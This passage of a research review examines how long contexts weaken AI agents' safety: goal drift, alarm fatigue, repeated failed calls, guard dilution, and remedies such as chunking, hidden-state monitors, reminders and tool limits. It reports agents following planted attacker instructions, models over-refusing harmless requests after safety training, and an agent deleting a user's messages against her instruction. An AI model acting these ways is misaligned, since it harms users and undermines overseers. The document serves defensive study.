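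They also found that agents failed more by leaving the wrong shares in the portfolio than by buying more of them. Leaving the shares there is a failure to act, as is ignoring an alarm.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system prompt instructed the agents to maximise profit, while messages during the simulation pressed them to reduce emissions. The newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly when they worked alone for 30 rounds. In another test, they took over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted from the same goal over 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without reasoning adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The versions with reasoning resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across all the tests.

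The newer models had handled a record of similar length when it was their own, so length can't be the main reason they failed when given GPT-4o-mini's. But they also inherited GPT-4o-mini's portfolio, and had to sell shares to return to the goal. In a harder version of the test, many of them invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. They may have been copying the behaviour in the record, or they may tend not to undo earlier decisions.

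Another experiment by Menon and colleagues comes closest to a conflict between a system prompt and a history of examples. An agent worked towards profit for 15 rounds, and then they edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The record showed the agent correctly following its old instructions, with no planted mistakes. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. With reasoning, Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. An engineer who lowers the pump's limit at midnight by editing the system prompt could run into the same problem, because several hours of examples would still reflect the old limit.

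Good examples should also be able to strengthen a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) followed agents over two successive decisions and found that both keeping and breaking a rule tended to persist. In one setting, a manager ordered an agent using a DeepSeek model to break the rule. The agent resisted in 25 per cent of cases if nobody had pressured it before, and in 95 per cent if it had already resisted pressure from a manager. Selection may explain part of this difference, because the cases in which the agent had already resisted were probably those in which it was inclined to resist anyway.

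Agents kept following requirements but not bans, and Gamage couldn't tell whether the same effect or a difference in attention explained this. The cold-start study by Sun and colleagues found that agents became safer after a series of ordinary tasks. An overnight log could therefore make the pump agent more or less likely to stop at 9.2 bar, depending on how the agent responded to earlier warnings.

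## Do models stop heeding warnings that keep recurring?

Almost nobody has tested this directly. A determined search for controlled experiments on false alarms, dismissed alerts, repeated reminders and alert sorting by models found only one test of alarm fatigue in a language model, a pilot with five scenarios and no control condition. Other experiments are similar, but they either leave out the history of false warnings or don't measure how the model responds to a real one.

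The word "fatigue" can be misleading here. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) uses it to describe how models' output gets worse as they write a long text, and measures it partly by how much their attention to the prompt declines. This is closer to dilution than to alarm fatigue, and it doesn't involve warnings.

### The fatigue pilot

Failure-First ran both the fatigue pilot and the context-length pilot in which truncation removed the safety instructions. The fatigue pilot's five scenarios put a model in charge of a warehouse robot, a surgical assistant, a driverless shuttle, a drone at a chemical plant and a demolition robot. Each scenario lists 12 to 25 dismissed alarms, then describes a real hazard.

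The model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 1.5 billion parameters, and its answers were bad. When a patient's blood oxygen fell to 85 per cent and heart rate rose to 145 after the surgeon had dismissed 20 alerts, the model concluded that no alert was needed. At the chemical plant, the instructions required an evacuation once hydrogen sulphide went above 10 parts per million. The level was 15 and rising, but the model wrote a monitoring plan instead.

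The three grading methods gave different failure counts for the five answers. Simple automatic rules counted all five as failures, but the project describes these rules as unreliable. The small model that had written the answers also graded them. It gave a usable verdict on only three and counted one as a failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 6 to 79 per cent. For the manual grading, the project's text reports four failures, but its table lists three answers as "fatigued" and two as "mixed".

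Even five clear failures wouldn't show that the dismissed alarms caused them, because nobody ran the same hazards without the alarms. The model also failed three of the project's four dilution scenarios and most of the tests of several other kinds. Failure-First acknowledges that it can't separate fatigue from the general weakness of such a small model, and says that a proper test needs models with at least 7 billion parameters. Only the shuttle scenario hints that the earlier alarms mattered, because the model cited 25 false detections caused by rain when it dismissed a real pedestrian as another false detection.

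The scenarios also mix two kinds of history. False alarms set off by rain that looks like a pedestrian are evidence that the sensor makes mistakes. In the warehouse scenario, a supervisor overrode a height limit 15 times, but the alarms may well have been right each time. Those overrides are evidence about how much risk the supervisor accepts, not about the sensor.

### Agents that repeat a failed action

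An agent that keeps making the same mistake also keeps receiving the same error message, which is a kind of recurring warning. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how such messages affect six small models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The models worked on simulated office tasks, such as finding a contact or writing a file. At a fixed point in each task, Gumaan added a wrong tool call and its error message to the context and compared how likely the model was to write that call before and after:

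G = ln P(call before the failure) − ln P(same call after the failure)

G is positive if the error message makes the failed call less likely, as intended. G was negative for all six models. It averaged −17.4 for a whole call, or about −1 per token, so each token of the failed call became roughly 2.8 times as likely. In a choice between the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6 to 54 per cent.

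When the models wrote their most likely next call, they reproduced the failed one exactly in 19 per cent of cases, compared with none before the failure. Nearly all of these repeats came from three models in the SmolLM2 family. The other three repeated the call in at most 3 per cent of cases.

To find the cause, Gumaan kept the call the same and changed only the message after it, which reported a failure, reported a success or neutrally acknowledged the call. The neutral message alone produced 83 per cent of the effect. The models were therefore mostly copying text from their context through in-context learning, and marking that text as a mistake made little difference.

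Further failures strengthened the tendency to repeat a failed call. In two of the models, another repeat was about 28 times as likely after two failures of the same call as after one. A third failure only doubled that likelihood, to about 56 times the level after one failure.

An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not change the tendency to repeat them. Replacing the quoted call with a short description of what had gone wrong reduced that tendency by 76 per cent. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked about as well, so the benefit came from removing the call's text, not from the explanation.

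These were all measurements at a fixed point, but Gumaan also let one model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks. With the usual record of errors, 31 per cent of its failed calls were exact repeats of earlier ones. This fell to 24 per cent with the instruction and 16 per cent with the descriptions, but with so few tasks, chance could explain either drop. The instruction raised the share of tasks solved from 42 to 58 per cent, though the study doesn't identify why. Deleting the failed call altogether raised repeats to 80 per cent, because it returned the model to the context that had produced the mistake.

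This is only indirect evidence about alarm fatigue. Every error message was correct, so the models had no history of false alarms to learn from. They also responded badly to the very first message, whereas fatigue is a decline from a better response. The study does raise the possibility that, if the pump agent has answered sixty false warnings with "continuing", those replies could affect its next step more than the warnings do, and an instruction to take warnings seriously might not offset the replies' effect.

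The effect also shrank as models got larger within each family, and the study tested no model of the size companies normally use for agents. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested models such as Gemma-4-26B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with software that blocked tool calls that broke a rule and warned the agent. Even for the type of rule with the worst record, the agents repeated the blocked call after only 4.08 per cent of warnings. These warnings were all genuine too, and the count covers only the agent's next turn, so an agent that dropped the call but broke the same rule five turns later would still count as having heeded the warning.

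### Models that sort alerts

Companies already use language models to sort security alerts, most of which are false. Alarm fatigue seems likely in this setting, but most published tests have the model judge alerts one at a time, so they can't show whether it occurs.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Language models that read the alerts closed 90 per cent of the false ones, but they also closed every alert for 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks they saw. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it and some information about the accounts and devices involved, so a long run of false alarms in the context can't explain the misses. Without a baseline that has no earlier warnings, a fatigue experiment would wrongly count misses like these as fatigue.

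Other tests have found far fewer misses. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of 100 alerts, half of them real. On a second set, where 30 of 35 alerts were false, it found four of the five real ones. Five real alerts are too few to show that the larger share of false alarms made GPT-5 perform worse.

Repeated false alarms could also affect a model through training. Canale trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labelled past alerts. After a first round of ordinary training on correct answers, it closed 36 per cent of attack alerts of types it had not seen before. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, raised this to between 43 and 86 per cent across six runs, while a second round of ordinary training lowered it to 13 per cent. Training can evidently teach a model to dismiss unfamiliar dangers, but exposure to old alerts alone doesn't explain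 this, since the two methods had opposite effects.

Some developers deliberately teach models to distrust warnings. Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Memoir*, collected 865 alerts from a tool that looks for security flaws in Java programs, and 95.66 per cent were false. Their system summarises why past alerts were false and uses these summaries to judge new ones. It also checks whether an earlier reason applies to the new alert, to avoid dismissing a real flaw.

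With GPT-4o, the system dismissed all the false alerts in the test, and 97.66 per cent of the alerts it dismissed were false. The test set was 15 per cent of the alerts, or about 130, so the percentage is consistent with 125 false alerts among 128 dismissed ones. The other three would have been real flaws, out of only about five in the test set. Dismissing every alert unread would have scored almost as well. Tests of alarm fatigue need a separate count of missed hazards, because misses barely affect the overall score when nearly all warnings are false.

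Two other experiments vary the flow of alarms but not their reliability. Lindberg and Christiansson (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Adaptation Strategies in Physical Security Operations*, had models send guards to alarms in a simulated control room. When many alarms arrived close together and the prompt contained no worked examples, the software rejected 26.62 per cent of the model's actions. This is a problem of too many alarms at once, which is different from learning to ignore them.

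In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026), three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters repeated the same tool call in a long routine, and the call failed at rates from one in five to one in 10,000. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest at one failure in 20, averaging 28.4 words, and settled at 17 to 19 words for the rarest failures. But the length of an explanation doesn't show whether a model would have noticed the failure unprompted. The software also replaced earlier trials with a summary to save space, so the models never had the full routine in their context.

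### How much distrust is reasonable?

An agent that takes a warning less seriously after many false ones may be reasoning correctly. To call this fatigue, we need a benchmark for how much distrust the evidence justifies. The benchmark here is simple arithmetic with invented figures.

Suppose an agent starts with no idea how reliable a sensor is. It considers every possible share of real alarms, from none to all of them, equally likely. After n alarms in a row have turned out false, the probability that the next one is real is

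1 / (n + 2)

After 20 false alarms this is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent.

The agent may also have other evidence, such as a separate gauge that shows 9.2 bar. If this reading is 100 times more likely during a real emergency than during a false alarm, it multiplies the odds of a real emergency by 100. The odds rise from 1:21 to 100:21, which is a probability of 83 per cent.

Whether to stop the pump also depends on the costs. If ignoring a real emergency costs 100 times as much as a needless stop, stopping is right whenever

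100 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the emergency is real. This holds when p is above 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

| False alarms so far | Next alarm is real, no other evidence | Next alarm is real, with the gauge reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 14% | 94% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 83% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

An agent with these costs should still stop the pump after 60 false alarms, even without the gauge reading. It should ignore an alarm that has no other evidence behind it only after about 100 false alarms. With the gauge reading, it should keep stopping the pump until it has seen about 10,000.

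Long runs of false alarms are realistic when real events are rare. If a pump sensor gives about 100 false warnings for each true one, the first 20 will all be false about 82 per cent of the time.

The benchmark depends heavily on what the agent believes at the start. If the sensor's manual led it to expect that about 1 alarm in 100 is real, then after 20 false alarms it might reasonably put the chance that the next one is real at 0.8 per cent and ignore it, unless it had other evidence. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that language models often start with inaccurate beliefs about a biased coin but then update them more or less correctly as they see more flips. A model could therefore seem fatigued only because it expected few real alarms from the beginning. The same study found that the flips outweighed a statement about the coin's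 bias. By analogy, a system prompt that describes a sensor as reliable may have little effect after 20 false alarms, and in this case that may be reasonable.

The agent also needs to know how serious each kind of mistake is. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tells the model in its prompt that missing an attack is far worse than escalating needlessly. It also tells the model not to close an alert merely because its searches found nothing else suspicious. Without such guidance, a model that ignores a warning may have assumed that stopping needlessly is a serious mistake.

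Alarm fatigue can then be defined as a shortfall from this benchmark that grows with the number of false warnings. A model that misses as many emergencies after no false alarms as after 60 has a problem other than alarm fatigue. With the costs above and no other evidence, a model that ignores the hundred-and-first alarm is responding correctly.

Accuracy would be a poor measure of the shortfall. Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in human analysts' decision quality as accuracy at the start of a shift minus accuracy later in the shift. But if only 1 alert in 100 is real, an analyst who dismisses every alert unread is still 99 per cent accurate. Expected loss is a better measure because it weights missed emergencies by how serious they are.

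In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven recent models on a benchmark of this kind. In each of 324 scenarios, a model made three decisions in a row about whether to rely on, check or help a partner who sometimes made mistakes. The prompts included the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best decision at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 96.9 per cent of scenarios, and the weakest model, Qwen3.8 27B, did so in 56.5 per cent.

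They also wrote 36 pairs of histories in which the earlier actions were the same but the evidence about the partner or the rules of the situation differed. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice in exactly the pairs where the difference justified it, but it picked the best option in both histories in only 86.1 per cent of pairs. In one scenario, it bought extra protection after the partner had succeeded and even more after the partner had failed. In 32 other scenarios, checking the partner's work was not worthwhile, but Claude Sonnet 5 did it in 29 of them.

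These models were too careful, the opposite of alarm fatigue. But the history covered only three decisions, and the prompts gave the models all the information they needed for the calculation. The results show that some models can weigh a partner's record sensibly, but they don't show whether those models would still do so after sixty false alarms in an overnight log.

### An experiment that would settle the question

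The pump log would make a good test. Every version would have 480 entries of the same length and end with the same entry, which contains a warning and a gauge reading of 9.2 bar. Of the earlier entries, 0, 5, 20 or 60 would also contain a warning. Since every version would be equally long, a difference between them could not be due to length or to the final entry making up a smaller share of the text.

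The earlier warnings would be of three kinds. In the first, a check confirms the danger and the agent stops the pump. In the second, a check finds nothing and the agent carries on. In the third, nobody checks and the engineer tells the agent to carry on. If the engineer dismisses warnings regardless of whether they are true, the dismissals give the agent no reason to trust the sensor less.

Another version would replace the final warning with one from a different sensor, such as a smoke detector, along with a matching sign of real danger. Sixty false pressure warnings give the agent little reason to ignore a smoke alarm. Together, these versions could distinguish three explanations for a weaker response. The table shows how each kind of history should affect the agent's readiness to stop the pump, compared with a log with no earlier warnings.

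| Explanation | After false warnings | After unchecked dismissals | After true warnings | New sensor, after false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned distrust | lower | little change | higher | little change |
| Copying earlier replies | lower | lower | higher | lower |
| Habituation to repeated text | lower | lower | lower | little change |

Gumaan's method could also test whether the agent is copying its earlier replies. The experimenter would replace those replies with neutral descriptions and leave the warnings and the results of the checks in place. If the agent then stopped the pump as often as in the log without warnings, its earlier replies would have caused the difference.

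All models should be tested on exactly the same history. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) does this for agents stuck in a loop. It freezes the context after an agent has repeated a failed action several times, up to six, and tests whether another model continues the loop. But with a frozen history, a model has to continue from replies it might never have written, so a smaller test should also let each model work through the whole night itself.

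Some logs need a harmless ending, with the usual warning but a normal gauge reading. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), a model given a neutral prompt never wrongly told users that conditions were calm in 69 answers to real weather alerts, but it also raised some alarm on 87.5 per cent of quiet days. The result on real alerts alone therefore doesn't show whether the model could tell dangerous days from quiet ones. Harmless endings would also let researchers calculate discriminability and criterion.

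After the last entry, the experimenter should ask the agent, in a separate copy of the context, whether the pump is in danger, because its answer may not match what it does. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), five models received false notices about payments, passwords and deadlines. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful request in 27 to 99 per cent of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. A model that acts on a message it distrusts makes a different mistake from one that ignores a warning it believes, but both act against their stated judgement.

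Scoring should be fairly easy if stopping the pump is a tool call that software can record. Written answers need human graders, or at least automatic grading checked against human grades. In the weather study, an automatic search for certain phrases caught only 4 of the 57 false reassurances that human readers found.

The experiment would need about 200 runs per condition to detect a fall from 90 to 80 per cent in how often an agent stops the pump. Three kinds of warning at three frequencies, plus the log without warnings, make ten conditions, and adding a version of each with a harmless ending makes twenty. That comes to 4,000 runs and roughly 200 million tokens per model, not counting the extra versions. The runs should use many different machines and hazards, since 200 repeats of one pump log would show only how a model handles that log.

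A short trial should come first, to find hazards that each model catches most of the time but not always. If a model stops the pump in every run at 9.2 bar, false warnings might be more likely to affect its decision at 8.1 bar.

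## What restores safety behaviour in long contexts, and at what cost?

Several remedies restore much of the safety behaviour that long contexts weaken, but most of them also make a system flag or refuse more harmless material. Each remedy addresses a particular failure. For example, splitting a text into pieces helps a guard model that overlooks a dangerous passage, but it does not help an agent whose instructions have dropped out of its context.

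### Judging a long text in pieces

A guard model that misses a dangerous passage in a long text can often detect it when given only that passage. Chen and colleagues' chunked detection method therefore splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each piece separately, and labels the whole text unsafe if the guard labels any piece unsafe. A 100-word threat makes up 0.3 per cent of a 32,768-word text, but 39 per cent of a 256-word piece.

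Their other remedy, attention-head sharpening, leaves the text whole and adjusts the attention heads that already favour dangerous passages over padding. It divides these heads' scores by a number below one, the temperature τ, before softmax turns them into weights. For a single relevant token that leads n others by s points, the weight becomes

w = e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + n)

A token that scores 5 points above 32,000 others gets 0.5 per cent of the weight at τ = 1 and 41 per cent at τ = 0.5. Sharpening doesn't require knowing where the danger is, but the dangerous passage must already score higher than the rest. If an irrelevant passage scores highest, sharpening gives that passage more weight instead. Sharpening also requires access to the guard's internals, while chunking works with any guard.

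With either remedy, Chen and colleagues first run the guard normally and accept any "unsafe" label. If the label is "safe", they usually run the guard again, with settings that depend on the text's length and on whether it is a user's request or a model's answer. They tested six guards on five collections of long texts. Two collections contained only attacks, so they measured unsafe recall on those. On the other three they measured F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct.

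The average score rose from 61.8 to 83.6 with chunking and to 74.3 with sharpening. Chunking helped most where dilution was worst. In the main collection, as length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, the guards' average F1 fell from 82.7 to 40.2 without a remedy, but only from 85.0 to 79.4 with chunking.

The gains varied widely between guards. Chunking raised the scores of two Nemotron guards by 40 points each, but Qwen3Guard gained less than 2 points and PolyGuard gained nothing. Some of the improvement had little to do with dilution. YuFeng-XGuard's recall on many-shot attacks rose from 11 to 100 per cent, mainly because 88 per cent of its original answers had been unreadable. That result accounts for about 3 of the 22 points.

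For the longest texts, chunking processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single run of the guard, and sharpening 1.8 times as many.

### False alarms from many pieces

Chunking gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless text of 32 pieces is

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28%

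With 512 pieces, it is over 99 per cent. Errors within one text are probably not independent, since a guard that wrongly flags one paragraph of a medical article may well flag the next. The true rate is therefore lower, but it still rises with the number of pieces. The table shows the average false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues measured for six guards with a fixed piece size.

| Words per piece | False alarms, texts of 256 words | False alarms, texts of 32,768 words | Pieces in the longer texts |
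|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 21.8% | 75.5% | 512 |
| 128 | 17.8% | 57.7% | 256 |
| 256 | 14.2% | 45.4% | 128 |
| 512 | 14.2% | 34.9% | 64 |

Ordinary documents, such as company emails or medical records, could produce even more false alarms because they would not go through the filter that Chen and colleagues applied to their Wikipedia text.

Choosing the piece size by length avoids the worst of these rates. With that adjustment, the false-alarm rate in the main collection rose from 16.9 per cent to 29.4 per cent with chunking and to 21.9 per cent with sharpening. In two collections of long model answers, sharpening lowered the false-alarm rate, while chunking raised it in one and slightly lowered it in the other.

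Chen and colleagues point out that precision hardly changed, at 82 per cent before chunking and 80 per cent after it. Their averages imply that recall rose from roughly 54 per cent to 84 per cent. But 58 per cent of the texts in the main collection were dangerous, far more than most guards would see in use. If only 100 of 10,000 texts were dangerous, the guard would catch about 84 of them with chunking instead of 54, but its false alarms would rise from about 1,700 to 2,900. Each alert would be nearly as trustworthy as before, with about 35 false alarms for every true one compared with 31. However, reviewers, who can suffer from alarm fatigue, would have over 70 per cent more alerts to read.

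A stricter threshold for each piece would reduce false alarms, but the guard would also catch fewer dangerous pieces. To keep the false-alarm rate for a whole text of 32 pieces at 1 per cent, the guard could wrongly flag only about 0.03 per cent of harmless pieces. In the signal detection model, a guard that catches 90 per cent of dangerous pieces at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per piece would catch only about 58 per cent at this stricter threshold.

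### Hazards spread over several pieces

Chunking can't detect a hazard that isn't visible in any single piece, such as a slow leak in the pump. The reading of 9.2 bar also looks harmless in a piece that doesn't include the limit of 8 bar, so the software would have to copy the rule into every piece. Overlapping the pieces would help with a threat split across a boundary, but not with evidence thousands of words apart.

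Fu and colleagues' split requests suggest that chunking could miss a lot. In 139 of their 300 split versions, the checking model found no hint of danger in any single piece, so even a good guard that saw the pieces separately would have had little reason to flag them. Chen and colleagues' first run on the whole text might still catch some of these, but dilution weakens that run. Chen and colleagues' main test placed each dangerous passage in one spot, so it doesn't measure how often split requests would be missed.

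An alternative is to add up evidence over the whole session. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, built a monitor that reads the agent's hidden state after each new message or tool result. It measures how far the state has moved since the start in a direction associated with attacks:

A = (h_now − h_start) · u

Here h is the hidden state and u is the direction learned for each model from 30 harmful and 30 harmless sessions. Several small movements can together trigger an alarm even if none would do so alone.

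Ordinary work also moves the hidden state, partly just because the session has progressed, which resembles the shift with length that Ronchetti describes. In one set of attacks, where on average about two of every seven messages or tool results contained a planted instruction, the first version of the monitor caught 7 to 40 per cent of the attacks, depending on the model. When Wang and colleagues removed the directions in which harmless sessions vary most, it caught 60 to 85 per cent and raised no false alarms. In another set, where users built up a harmful task from permissible steps, it caught every attack on all six models, with an average false-alarm rate of 12 per cent.

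These sessions had contexts of a few thousand tokens at most, so the results don't show how well the monitor would work after a whole night. The monitor may also respond to instructions more than to danger. In a test on one model, the learned direction flagged 98 per cent of harmless instructions that the researchers had planted in the same way as harmful ones. The pump log contains no planted instruction, so the monitor might well miss the reading of 9.2 bar.

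### Safety instructions and reminders

Safety instructions can help even when they are placed at the start of a long context. Fu and colleagues added a system prompt that asked models to consider whether the combined information could be harmful. The table shows the results for split harmful requests, averaged across all three context lengths, and how many of 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects were completely refused.

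| Model | Safe answers, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

At 64,000 tokens, the instruction still raised the share of safe answers to requests with a missing link, from 40 to 95 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and from 13 to 67 per cent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also refused slightly fewer harmless requests, so general caution doesn't explain its improvement. Greater caution probably does explain some of the gain in the other two models. The instruction told the models to look for the specific kind of harm in the test, so a general instruction to be safe might do less.

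Warning agents about the limits of their authority also helped, though the size of the effect is harder to judge. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 12 agents through 1,072 simulated work scenarios under two prompts. One told the agent it was trusted to work independently within its normal duties. The other strictly prohibited actions outside those duties and told the agent to consider the risks of its actions. On average, 47.1 per cent of all episodes were unsafe, and the warning lowered the rate for most of the five types of risk.

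This comparison had no neutral prompt, so it can't show whether the warning made the agents safer or the expression of trust made them less safe. Episodes in the main test lasted at most four turns, which is too short to show whether a warning's effect fades.

Wang and colleagues took sessions in which an agent had followed an attacker's instruction, rewound them to just before the harmful action, added a one-line reminder and let the agent continue. A test counted as a success only if the agent dropped the attacker's action and kept working on the user's task. The reminder succeeded in 52 per cent of cases for Qwen3-14B, 47 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 20 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

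They compared the reminder with two ways of steering the model's hidden state away from the direction associated with attacks. One appends a few artificial tokens, tuned by an algorithm, to the context. With unfamiliar tools, it succeeded in at most 10 per cent of cases, about the same as a version tuned with a random direction. The reminder clearly worked better than this method.

The other method changes the hidden state directly. It succeeded in 68 per cent of 37 cases for Qwen3-14B, more than the reminder did, but this was the best result from many combinations of layer and strength. With only 37 cases, the true rate could be as low as about 52 per cent. At the same strength, success fell to about 5 per cent outside the middle layers. A reminder is easier to use because it needs no such tuning, and it leaves a visible record in the context.

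Reminders can also backfire. When the monitor raises an alarm, it adds a reminder that quotes the suspicious text and tells the agent not to follow it. In one data-theft test, the reminder raised the attack's success rate against Qwen3-8B from 33 to 87 per cent. Wang and colleagues think small models mistake the quotation for their latest instruction. In a separate test, a warning without a quotation worked better for Qwen3-8B but worse for three larger models. Gumaan's small models also did better with a description of a failed call than with the call itself.

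If a reminder doesn't work, the software can replace the suspicious text with a note that it was withheld, or force the agent to refuse. The following averages cover six models in a simulated workplace chat system and include only sessions in which the monitor raised an alarm.

| Response to the alarm | Attack succeeded | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Reminder with quotation | 12% | 50% |
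| Suspicious text withheld | 4% | 33% |
| Forced refusal | 0% | 13% |

The reminder was the only response that prevented most attacks without reducing the amount of work the agent completed. Withholding text prevented more attacks but sometimes removed information the agent needed.

### Do constant reminders lose their effect?

Nobody seems to have tested whether reminders lose their effect over a long session. Wang and colleagues consider a constant reminder safe for ordinary work because Qwen3-14B still made a tool call in all 32 harmless cases and called the same function in 94 per cent of them. But each case was a single context, and an agent that has seen the same reminder hundreds of times might respond differently.

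ToolShield, which keeps fixed safety guidelines in the context for the whole session, lowered the success rate of attacks built from permissible steps from 84 to 55 per cent. The monitor, which adds a reminder only after an alarm, lowered it to 25 per cent. The two defences differed in wording as well as timing, so this gap doesn't show that the constant guidelines had lost their effect. The scoring favoured the monitor, because its reminder instructed the agent to say that it couldn't help, and an attack counted as successful if the agent's final reply was not a refusal.

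Repeating a reminder could strengthen or weaken its effect, depending on whether the pump agent answers each one by checking the reading or just by writing "continuing". A test could use logs of equal length with 0, 10 or 400 earlier reminders and the same final reminder just before the dangerous reading. If the agent stopped the pump less often after 400 earlier reminders than after none, the final reminder would have lost some of its effect.

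Until someone runs such a test, software could delete the old reminder whenever it adds a new one, so that the context always contains a single copy, close to the next action. This would also save space, because repeating a 40-token rule every minute for eight hours adds about 19,000 tokens to a log of 49,000.

### Safety training on long texts

Safety training may transfer poorly to long contexts if all its examples are short. Huang and colleagues created about 17,000 training examples, averaging 40,900 tokens, that each pair a long text and a question with a safe answer. They trained six open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on these examples. The models gave safer responses on LongSafetyBench, including on tasks that weren't part of the training, and their general abilities didn't decline.

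To test whether the long texts mattered, Huang and colleagues trained two of the models on ordinary long-document tasks and a short version of the set, which had the same questions and answers but no long texts. These models improved less on LongSafetyBench than models trained on the long version. Training on safety and long texts separately was therefore not a full substitute for training on them together.

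This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because removing a text also changes what the model learns from the example. To learn to decline a question about a harmful document, a model has to read the document, but from the short version it learns to decline the question without a document. Padding the short examples with unrelated text would show whether length itself matters in training.

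The gains may not carry over fully to real use either. Half of the ten tasks in LongSafetyBench also appear in the training set, and the benchmark is multiple-choice. The ability tests in the main comparison cover general knowledge and reading, not harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they can't measure over-refusal.

The main drawback of safety training can be over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Fu and colleagues tested SafePATH and STAR-1, two methods for making reasoning models safer, on the small model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. When harmful requests were split into parts, the share of safe answers rose from 34 per cent to 82 per cent with SafePATH and 55 per cent with STAR-1. When harmful requests were explicit, it rose from 72 to 100 per cent with both methods. But the share of harmless requests that the model refused also rose, from 1.6 per cent to 41.2 per cent with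 SafePATH and 36.4 per cent with STAR-1.

A rough signal detection calculation suggests that the model had become more reluctant to answer without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If we treat the rate of safe answers to split requests as H and the over-refusal rate as F, d′ falls from 1.74 to 1.15 with SafePATH and 0.47 with STAR-1. These figures are only a guide, because some safe answers were not refusals and the harmless requests came from a different collection. Still, a model that refuses more than a third of harmless requests would be of little use to most people.

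The system prompt that Fu and colleagues tested improved safety more and caused far less over-refusal, but they used larger models and different harmless requests. Testing the prompt on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would allow a fair comparison. Warm-up tasks and greater reasoning effort also improved safety in some tests and, like the system prompt, need no retraining.

### Keeping rules outside the history

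Software can protect a rule from compaction by storing it separately and copying it word for word into the context after each summary. The rule then stays intact however long the session lasts.

There seem to be no controlled tests of how much this helps. It should work for instructions in the system prompt, which agent software usually keeps anyway. Rules that a user gives during the session are harder to protect because something has to recognise them as rules. If the model chooses which messages to store, it can miss a rule, just as it can when writing a summary. A button for marking an instruction as permanent would avoid this, but users would have to remember to press it.

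Stored rules also need updating. If the engineer lowers the limit from 8 to 7 bar in an ordinary message, software that keeps restoring the old rule will give the agent two conflicting limits. A rule that is always in the context can still lose influence through dilution or distance. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, some agents kept to their old goal even when the new one was in the system prompt.

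### Limits in the tools

A limit built into a tool still works if an instruction drops out of the model's context or the model fails to follow it. For example, an email program could refuse to delete anything until the user confirms it on screen. The OpenClaw agent could not then have deleted Summer Yue's messages without her confirmation, even though it had apparently lost her instruction. Such limits are particularly well suited to enforcing bans, which Gamage found agents follow less reliably as contexts grow.

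Wang and colleagues tested tool limits with AgentSpec, which checks every tool call against written rules and blocks the ones that break them. In the simulated workplace chat system, the rules blocked actions that affected people or accounts the user's task had not authorised. No attack succeeded against any of the six models.

The rules also blocked ordinary work. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40 per cent of harmless tasks with the rules and 60 per cent without them, while Mistral-24B completed 10 per cent with them and 70 per cent without. One reason is that the researchers had derived the list of authorised targets from one model's behaviour, and other models did the same work differently. These percentages probably come from only about ten runs each, but the drop for Mistral-24B is too large to be due to chance alone.

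Rules written for one workplace caught almost nothing in another, because the tools had different names and functions. Attacks in which no single action broke a rule still succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of cases. A company would therefore have to write and maintain separate rules for each set of tools, and would still need a way to detect harm that builds up over several actions.

Blocking tool calls wouldn't help with the pump either, because the danger is that the agent does nothing. The pump's controller would have to shut it down automatically, either at 8 bar or whenever the agent failed to confirm on time that the pressure was within the limit. Both designs would also stop the pump when the sensor was wrong, and the second would stop it whenever the agent was merely slow.
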